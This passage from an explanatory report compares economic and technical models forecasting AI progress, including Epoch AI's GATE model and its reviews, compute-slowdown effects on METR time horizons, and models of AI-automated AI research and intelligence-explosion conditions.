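where x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. Adding 10% costs 1.3 times the list price, and adding 100% costs ten times. The table uses the default starting stock of 10²⁸ FLOP a year and assumes, for simplicity, that all the money goes on chips.

| Yearly spending | Compute added, relative to the stock | Value of the chips at list price |
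|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1.3 times | $13 billion |
| $25 trillion | 5.4 times | $54 billion |

In *GATE*, raising spending 125-fold adds only four times as many chips. At $200 billion, Epoch AI's estimate of spending in 2024, the stock of computing power grows about 2.7-fold a year after subtracting chips that wear out, close to the measured 2.6-fold. *GATE* therefore roughly matches the measured growth at actual spending levels, but it does so by assuming that most of the money goes to the extra cost of expanding quickly.

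That assumption looks wrong at $25 trillion, which buys the planner only $54 billion of chips at list price, less than the $60 billion that companies spent on them in the last quarter of 2025 alone. One reason is that Epoch AI counted only about a tenth of the world's compute as available for AI, and a given purchase costs more to rush when the existing stock is smaller. With ten times the stock, $25 trillion would buy about $280 billion of chips, roughly a year's purchases at the late-2025 rate. The spending forecast was therefore about a hundred times too high, but the number of chips that money would buy was not far from what companies got.

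The default growth forecast for 2027 is 23%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so the growth rate would have to rise almost eightfold within a year. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider this extremely unlikely.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast on the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that such growth needs output to rise by around a quarter in the average industry, including mining ore by hand and cleaning. Two years is very little time for AI to change those jobs, and *GATE* assumes that software can replace a person in any task without a robot.

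### Two reviews from opposite directions

Epoch AI asked economist Ben Golub and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to review the model before publication. Golub worried mostly about its economics, while Greenblatt thought it underestimated AI.

In his review for Epoch AI, Golub praised the model for separating improvements in software from improvements in hardware. He objected mainly to its fixed substitution parameter. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and AI could change during the years the model covers. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if the parameter changed over time or varied across the economy.

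Benzell made the related objection that *GATE* uses one number for how well any two tasks can replace each other, whether they are trimming a hedge and driving a bus or washing hair and cutting it. Epoch AI acknowledges in the paper that the real patterns are probably more complex and will change. The bottleneck table above shows output gains falling from 37-fold to 5.6-fold as this number changes, so the objection is serious for any forecast of how much growth automation brings.

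Golub also questioned the tradeoff between training compute and running compute. In *GATE*, a larger model needs less compute to run on hard tasks, yet the largest models usually cost the most per token. Both can be true if a larger model needs far fewer tokens to finish a job, but he wanted Epoch AI to explain this. The tradeoff matters because the squared shortfall term can raise compute per worker 100,000-fold, far more than the tenfold errors that modellers usually test.

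He also complained that the model left out investment taxes and subsidies, which would be easy to add and useful for policy. He disliked the idea of "accumulating" labour, because a firm accumulates software and chips and can switch digital workers on and off at will. Epoch AI kept the term in the paper as a metaphor, arguing that other ways of modelling AI would give similar predictions.

Greenblatt's notes, published as Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, were based on about three hours of reading. He could not tell how the model handled the questions he thought most important, such as how AI gets better at research as training grows and whether AI could help build chip factories faster. As far as he could see, the assumptions effectively left out AI that works faster or better than people. The playground's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median forecast.

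He also asked whether including running compute changed the results. According to the equations, it matters mainly when developers use running compute to make up for a small training run.

Greenblatt also asked how the returns to software research fall as software approaches its limits. In the published equations, *GATE* uses the same "room left" term for software as for hardware. The default limit is a 10,000-fold improvement. His criticism about research by AI holds, because only money speeds up research in the model.

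Epoch AI has not published a point-by-point reply to either review, but Potlogea and Ho do respond to the general charge that the model is too conservative. They say that *GATE* can produce software progress of several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, above 1,000% a year. The model cannot show AI software improving rapidly while the rest of the economy stays almost unchanged. They also note that criticism comes from both sides, and conclude that nobody should be very confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. That conclusion is reasonable, but objections from both sides don't show that a model is near the truth, since its errors need not cancel out.

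### When the program gives a wrong answer

The equations can't be solved exactly, so the program searches for the best plan. It starts with a guess for five decisions in each of about 160 years, then repeatedly adjusts all 800 numbers to raise the household's total benefit. The search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

The calculation can become unstable if the substitution parameter is far below zero or very close to it. The setting for households' willingness to shift consumption between years also causes problems when it is very high or very near one. If the FLOP gap is too narrow, automation can jump from one year to the next. Greenblatt found that the simulation never finished for one combination of settings.

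Epoch AI built in two checks. One compares the result with that of a much simpler plan, which should never do better. The other repeats the search with a different formula for the benefit of very high consumption. In the playground's instructions, Epoch AI also recommends changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether the result changes sharply.

The same advice applies to sensitivity tests. Someone who raises compute per worker tenfold should also try raising it eightfold and twelvefold. If output changes smoothly across the three runs, the effect probably comes from the model's economics. If output jumps, the search probably found a poor plan in at least one run.

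## How a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI that can do longer tasks

*GATE* and Davidson's model measure AI progress by the share of tasks that AI can do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead measure it by the length of those tasks. They estimate how much later AI would be able to do long tasks if a developer's compute grew more slowly. The estimated delays reach several years, partly because they assume that improving software also requires more and more compute.

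### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon to measure the length of tasks an AI can complete. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the successful times for each task. It then runs an AI six times on each task, fits a curve for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

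The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. It also isn't a sharp limit. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### Why the horizon grows in step with compute

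From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers used for research and training also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends with two equations. The first makes the horizon (Y) depend on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is software efficiency, and F is a function that the data have to determine. The second equation describes software progress:

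growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. More experiments speed up progress (λ), but each improvement makes the next one harder to find (β). Growth can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, which requires β × growth of A = λ × growth of E. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, and F is a power law, the two equations combine into

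growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Everything in front of g is constant, so halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

The paper puts γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the constant 0.885. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so the horizon doubles 1.77 times a year, or every 6.8 months, which is very close to the trend METR measured. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

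A one-off shortfall in compute has a milder effect than slower growth. A developer with a tenth of the compute but the same fourfold annual growth would eventually be 20 months behind and stay there.

**Researchers' labour.** In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let software progress depend on staff as well as experiments, with a weight of 0.67 on staff and 0.33 on compute. The equation becomes

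growth of Y = 0.454 × (1.31 × g + 0.64 × growth of staff)

OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, or 0.68 doublings. By the paper's rough calculation, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the horizon by 45% if staff keeps growing at that rate, and by 50% if hiring slows along with compute. The first figure is 43% if compute was previously growing fourfold a year and 45% if it was growing eightfold.

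The historical trends alone can't prove that compute drives the horizon, since anything else that grew exponentially over those years would fit just as well. The paper therefore also tests the link within two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes that share the same algorithms but took different amounts of compute to train. Across 30 data points, a single slope explains 91% of the variation in horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

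### A slowdown around 2028

Whitfill and colleagues based their scenario on OpenAI. They estimated the company's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and left out the compute that serves customers. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and then held growth at the 2029–2030 rate. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 pace. On these assumptions, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

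| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. On the old trend, going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about 14 months. In the table, the slowdown adds two years to that, so the horizon takes about a year and a half to double.

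The last row uses a curve that bends downwards, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a straight line. Using this curve more than triples the delay for one-week tasks, so the shape of F can matter as much as the slowdown. That shape is based on 30 data points from two model families.

### Starting from November 2026

METR's newer measurements move all these dates earlier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that the longest horizons of public models are 27 hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months, as before, starting from GPT-5's in August 2025, they would not have reached 27 hours until September 2027.

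A month of work is about 167 hours, 6.2 times the current horizon. Reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at the new pace. If compute growth halved immediately and the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, the horizon would double every 7.2 months and reaching a month of work would take 19 months. The table repeats the calculation for a year of work, or 2,000 hours.

| Task length at 50% success | Months from November 2026, current trend | Horizon growth falls 45% | Horizon growth falls 50% |
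|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 9 | 17 | 19 |
| One year | 22 | 41 | 45 |

If compute growth started to slow in 2028, as in the paper's scenario, the slowdown would come too late to delay AI that can do month-long tasks. It would delay AI that can do year-long tasks by about nine months.

Errors in the measured time horizons matter less than this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 re-analysis by ErnestScribbler, found that different treatments of the human task times change doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about four months of progress.

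### When hardware prices fall more slowly

A developer's compute grows through higher spending and cheaper hardware, so if hardware price-performance improves more slowly, faster growth in spending can make up for it. If spending grows 2.7-fold a year and price-performance improves 49% a year, compute grows fourfold a year. If price-performance instead improved 32% a year, as in the older trend, spending would have to grow about threefold a year to keep compute growing at the same rate.

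The next table gives the doubling time of the horizon if spending doesn't adjust, starting from 3.6 months when compute grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth of spending | Price-performance improves 49% a year | Price-performance improves 32% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 3.6 months | 3.9 months |
| 1.5-fold | 6.2 months | 7.3 months |
| None | 13 months | 18 months |

The slower hardware trend adds about a week and a half to each doubling while spending is rising fast, and more than five months once spending levels off.

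Even a developer with unlimited money may have to wait for compute. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about half a year for investments of up to $1 billion, while a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. Spending on the scale of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Compute growth can therefore slow while spending and price-performance are still rising.

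### Does better software need more compute?

The rise in METR's trend is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio between compute and the horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year. With the constant of 0.885, that would require compute for research and training to grow about 14-fold a year, but the world's AI computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year. Leading developers have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, but almost certainly not 14-fold a year.

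AI's own work on AI research may explain much of the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from compute.

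In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but he thinks a compute shortage could still hold research back later. He also attributes part of the acceleration to AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

If compute grows fourfold a year and contributes as much as before, and AI labour supplies all the extra speed, the paper's labour equation implies that halving compute growth would cut the growth of the horizon by only 18%. Month-long tasks would then arrive two months late instead of nine and a half. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because AI researchers run on the same chips and a slowdown would limit their numbers too.

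Epoch AI distinguishes algorithms that help models of any size from those that help only large ones. A developer whose training runs stopped growing would find fewer of the second kind. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster on fixed hardware, so their forecast would no longer apply if one began.

The equations describe the long run, after software progress has adjusted to the new growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues say that half of this adjustment takes only months when compute is growing very fast, and somewhat longer in a slowdown. If λ is one, it takes roughly as long as experiment compute takes to double, which is six months if compute grows fourfold a year and a year if it grows twofold.

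A one-year adjustment matters far more for a milestone nine months away than for one forecast for 2033. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, and software progress slows at the rate the equation implies, the delay for month-long tasks is about five and a half months instead of nine and a half.

### From longer tasks to automated work

None of the growth models has an input for time horizons, so a forecaster has to decide which horizon corresponds to, say, 20% of cognitive tasks. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, and they take longer than an experienced employee would. Most of the tasks involve software, and unlike the work in most jobs, all of them have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

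OpenAI's experience with its own research agents suggests that the difference is large. The agents completed only 46% of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI with a 27-hour horizon should complete nearly all tasks of that length. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for running models.

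*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete with 80% success. Extrapolating METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. Some of the tasks that researchers give AI may be impossible for anyone, which would make the internal horizons look too short, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

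A 133-fold gap is seven doublings, which would take about two years at the current pace METR reports. If a compute slowdown halved that pace, closing the gap would take more than four years. Both estimates could be too low, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the extrapolation.

AI models also lag on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful, although METR now rates the newest models as borderline above its bar for this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none performed as well as the organisation expects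 an employee to.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon may not always take the same improvement in ability, even on METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate that Whitfill and colleagues project includes the easier range, so it probably overstates how much each further increase in compute will lengthen the horizon.

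## Models of AI-run AI research: when software outweighs hardware

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of delays from slower compute growth leaves out the possibility that AI takes over its own development. Other recent models include it, assuming that AI does most AI research while the developer's stock of chips stays the same. In these models, compute per worker sets the starting speed, and the returns to research determine whether progress then accelerates or fades.

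### Software that enlarges its own workforce

AI labour is the number of AI researchers that a developer's chips can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

L = A × C ÷ c

where A is software efficiency, C is compute and c is compute per worker. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, who then improve the software again. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets c to one and combines this identity with a standard equation for research:

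growth of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here δ (delta) is a constant. As in the compute-slowdown model, β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A λ below one means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Putting the identity into the research equation gives

growth of A = δ × (C ÷ c)^λ × A^(λ − β)

With hardware fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r is λ ÷ β, the returns to research. In Davidson's model, r is 1.25, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

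Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* finds that software probably improves faster than the number of human researchers grows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

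All this evidence comes from years when compute grew quickly. Some software improvements help only in larger training runs, so Chan and colleagues warn that r would be lower with fixed hardware, which is the case these models describe.

### What a tenfold error in compute per worker does

Increasing compute per worker slows growth by the same factor at every level of software and has no effect on r. A tenfold increase makes every stage take ten times as long if λ is one, and about three times as long if λ is 0.5.

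Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens a day, enough to run 20 million AI researchers. They think the number of tokens each researcher needs could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Even the low figure far exceeds the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ.

The table shows how many times better software becomes in the first year if λ is one, people do no research, and software at first doubles every 4.5 months at the central compute per worker.

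| Returns to research (r) | Ten times the compute per worker | Central compute per worker | A tenth of the compute per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 100 million |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 14 | Infinite after 2.3 months |

Over one year, the error in compute per worker affects the results more than the returns to research do. In the left-hand column, the returns make almost no difference because software has hardly improved. In the central column, progress at the end of the year is two-thirds as fast as at the start if r is 0.8, and twice as fast as at the start if r is 1.4. The right-hand column mostly shows where the equation stops being usable, since software would reach its limits long before a 100-million-fold gain.

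If r is 1.4 and hardware stays fixed, a developer with the higher compute per worker needs 17 years to reach the pace at which the central case began. New chips would get it there in about 2.4 years at the recent growth rate of the world's AI computing power. Fixed hardware is therefore a reasonable assumption when the feedback is fast, but a poor one when it starts slowly.

Chan and colleagues calculate a fast case from average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a year of progress at the original pace would take five weeks. But with a λ of 1.40, progress would be 25 times slower if each worker needed ten times as much compute, and the 17 months would become about 35 years. A λ above one is also hard to believe, because it means that doubling the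 number of researchers more than doubles progress.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that the same equation reaches infinity after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. When they let improvements arrive at random times, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1, but the single date becomes a range of dates. They say these dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

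### How long each round of improvement takes

Ord objects that these equations treat feedback as continuous, while real improvements come in rounds. A developer has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gain in each round.

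An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times faster after those four years. From then on they improve 16-fold a year, and the growth rate stops rising.

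Chan and colleagues report that the longest training runs take at least three months, so that is a realistic minimum for some kinds of progress. Developers can improve an existing model in less time by not retraining it from scratch. Ord estimates that a round of improvement can take seconds for the programs that surround a model, months for a better training process, and decades for a new way of printing chips. Software can therefore go through many rounds before hardware completes one. But the shortest rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects those improvements to run out quickly.

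Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so the equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards this as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also make AI more intelligent.

### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks, because a million poor researchers may not be able to replace one excellent one. With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

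If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research, by the same formula that limits output in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli measures the two kinds of progress with separate returns, and both have to exceed one:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research labour

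capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizon ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

The growth rates are continuous. The tail index, k, describes how much research work consists of long tasks, and s is the share of time horizon growth that comes from software. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the substitution parameter. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits the value of the other.

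Neither formula includes the physical stock of chips or compute per worker. These affect how fast research runs, but not whether it eventually accelerates.

Tadepalli drew the six uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Progress accelerated in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns had a median of 1.07 and were above one in 56% of draws. Capability returns had a median of 2.01 and were above one in 85%. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the data are poor.

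### Which inputs cause the uncertainty

Tadepalli uses Sobol indices to find out which inputs matter most. An input's index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned that input's true value.

Suppose an explosion requires two independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding. An explosion then happens in a quarter of cases, and the variance of a yes-or-no result is p × (1 − p), here 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If researchers learn whether one condition holds, the variance becomes zero when it fails, because an explosion is impossible, and 0.25 when it holds, because the chance of an explosion is then 50%. The average is 0.125, a third less than before, so that condition's index is one-third. The other condition's index is also one-third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two conditions, and learning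 about only one of them cannot remove it.

The table gives Tadepalli's inputs and their indices, with growth rates converted into yearly multiples and the tail index into a share of work.

| Input | Central value | Range | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research labour | 2.4-fold | 1.9 to 3.2 | 0.11 |
| Remaining human work automated by each doubling of the time horizon | 60% | 30% to 73% | 0.02 |
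| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Share of time horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 6.9-fold | 4.8 to 10.6 | 0.00 |

The indices add up to 0.61, so interactions cause the other 39% of the variance. Davidson based his ranking on one-at-a-time analysis, which cannot measure interactions. Time horizon growth matters, but its index is low because capability usually improves fast enough anyway, so better data on it would rarely change the answer. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the central capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1, but efficiency would still be the limit.

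The estimate of efficiency growth is a weighted average of four very different numbers. Half the weight goes to the threefold yearly improvement that *The Price of Progress* inferred from the prices of open models. That number alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, is a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period from 2012 to 2023. By that measure, efficiency returns are only about 0.1, and software progress on fixed hardware would soon fade.

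### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach milestones in automating AI research. It extends METR's time horizon trend to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff. It then projects improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI surpasses the best human researchers. Compute keeps growing throughout, but software contributes more than half of the progress in most simulations.

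With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, the median date is late 2030. Lifland's own forecast is later, mid-2032, mainly because it allows for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. In the simulations, AI has a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. Superintelligence here means AI that is far beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

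The next table shows how different assumptions change the forecast dates. The first two rows start from the settings used by Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's creators, under which the automated coder arrives in about 2029. The other rows show why the group's median-parameter forecast for the "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone, moved from January 2027 in its previous model to December 2031.

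| Change in assumptions | Shift in the date |
|---|---|
| Time horizon doublings do not get easier | 5 years later |
| Doublings do not get easier, but each takes about four months, as in recent data | About 1 year later |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all coding | About 2 years later |
| Developers' compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Software progress also needs compute for experiments | About 1 year later |
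| Other estimates updated, mostly for the time horizon trend | About 1 year later |

The shape of the time horizon trend affects the forecast far more than projected compute growth does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes can move the projected arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. There is little evidence for this parameter, since METR's trend covers only a few years and tasks much shorter than those the forecast depends on.

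METR's simpler model does not use the time horizon. METR tested each parameter by fixing it at different values while drawing the others at random, so the result does not depend on a single set of best guesses. The two parameters that delayed the automation of research most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly automation rises with effective compute. The others had modest effects.

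The AI Futures Project also asks whether better research taste could make progress accelerate with no additional compute or coding ability. It could in 38% of simulations, but in the median case each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before. More coders add less and less in this model because they run out of compute for experiments, while better taste still gets more out of each experiment. Once experiments are short of compute, a tenfold error in the estimated compute per AI coder should therefore matter little.

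### Research also needs compute for experiments

Most of the equations so far treat research as pure thinking, but researchers also have to run experiments on chips to test their ideas. If labour cannot replace experiments, a huge AI workforce on fixed hardware would spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute determines how serious this is. The table shows how much more research a developer gets from ten or a hundred times the labour, with experiment compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

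| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

A developer that expects a hundredfold increase in labour gets only a tenfold one if each worker needs ten times as much compute as expected. Its research output then falls short of expectations by almost nine-tenths if labour and compute are strong substitutes, but by less than a tenth if their elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

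Whitfill and Wu also show that r > 1 is enough for acceleration only when the elasticity is above one. When the elasticity is exactly one, r has to exceed one divided by labour's share of research spending, so if compute accounts for two-thirds of that spending, r would have to be above three, well beyond the central estimates. When the elasticity is below one, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

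The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the developers' compute per employee rose even faster than its relative price fell. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

But useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting experiments near the size of those runs instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Better software does not relax this limit, because it makes the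 training runs and the experiments more efficient by the same factor.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, which undermines the second estimate in particular. Developers can also learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

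Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model's highest value for the growth of research labour comes from a calculation that counts experiment compute as a research input. With that value, the central efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. Counting experiment compute is therefore enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown in the central case, even before accounting for how poorly labour replaces it.

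### Evidence from AI developers in 2026

AI already does much of the work at leading developers. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

That rise allows a rough check of Tadepalli's capability condition. The share of work left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a continuous rate of decline of 70% a year. Tadepalli's central values require a rate of 34%. If software caused only 46% of the change, as Tadepalli assumes for the time horizon, the rate is 32%, just below that. Five months at one company is a very short record, and the share of work AI does may differ from the share it could do.

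By mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday, according to Li and colleagues. Its chips could run far more agents, so compute per worker probably did not limit AI's role in its research. Li and colleagues note that such figures measure activity, not the returns to research.

METR's assessment in November 2026, which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace, is closer to what the models need. That is at the bottom of Forethought's expected range for when AI first automates AI research, which runs from 2 to 32 times with a median of eight. (Forethought compares with 2020–2024, METR with a slightly later period.) The assessment shows that AI labour can speed up research, but not that r is above one, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and one speedup isn't enough to tell whether the next will come sooner.

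AI's research skills are still uneven. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI is sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, a skill close to what the AI Futures Project calls research taste. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### From AI progress to economic output

None of these models forecasts gross world product. Ord, Li and colleagues, Tadepalli, and Whitfill and Wu describe only the growth of AI software or labour. The AI Futures Model also gives dates for general abilities, but only by translating roughly from AI's skill at research. The models of Hanson, Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Erdil and Besiroglu forecast output, as does *GATE*. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model forecasts both output and AI progress. A newer model, in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When does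 automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), treats AI as one sector of a wider economy. Chan and colleagues note that it gives conditions under which research labour and economic output would both grow without limit.

A forecaster can also put the software gains into one of the growth models. A thousandfold gain in the efficiency of running AI would make up for a thousandfold error in compute per worker. Hardware would take about 17 years to do the same if compute per dollar kept growing at its recent pace of 49% a year. But efficiency only helps with tasks that AI can do. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let current methods master work that can't be scored automatically. In the growth models, such work would keep limiting output.
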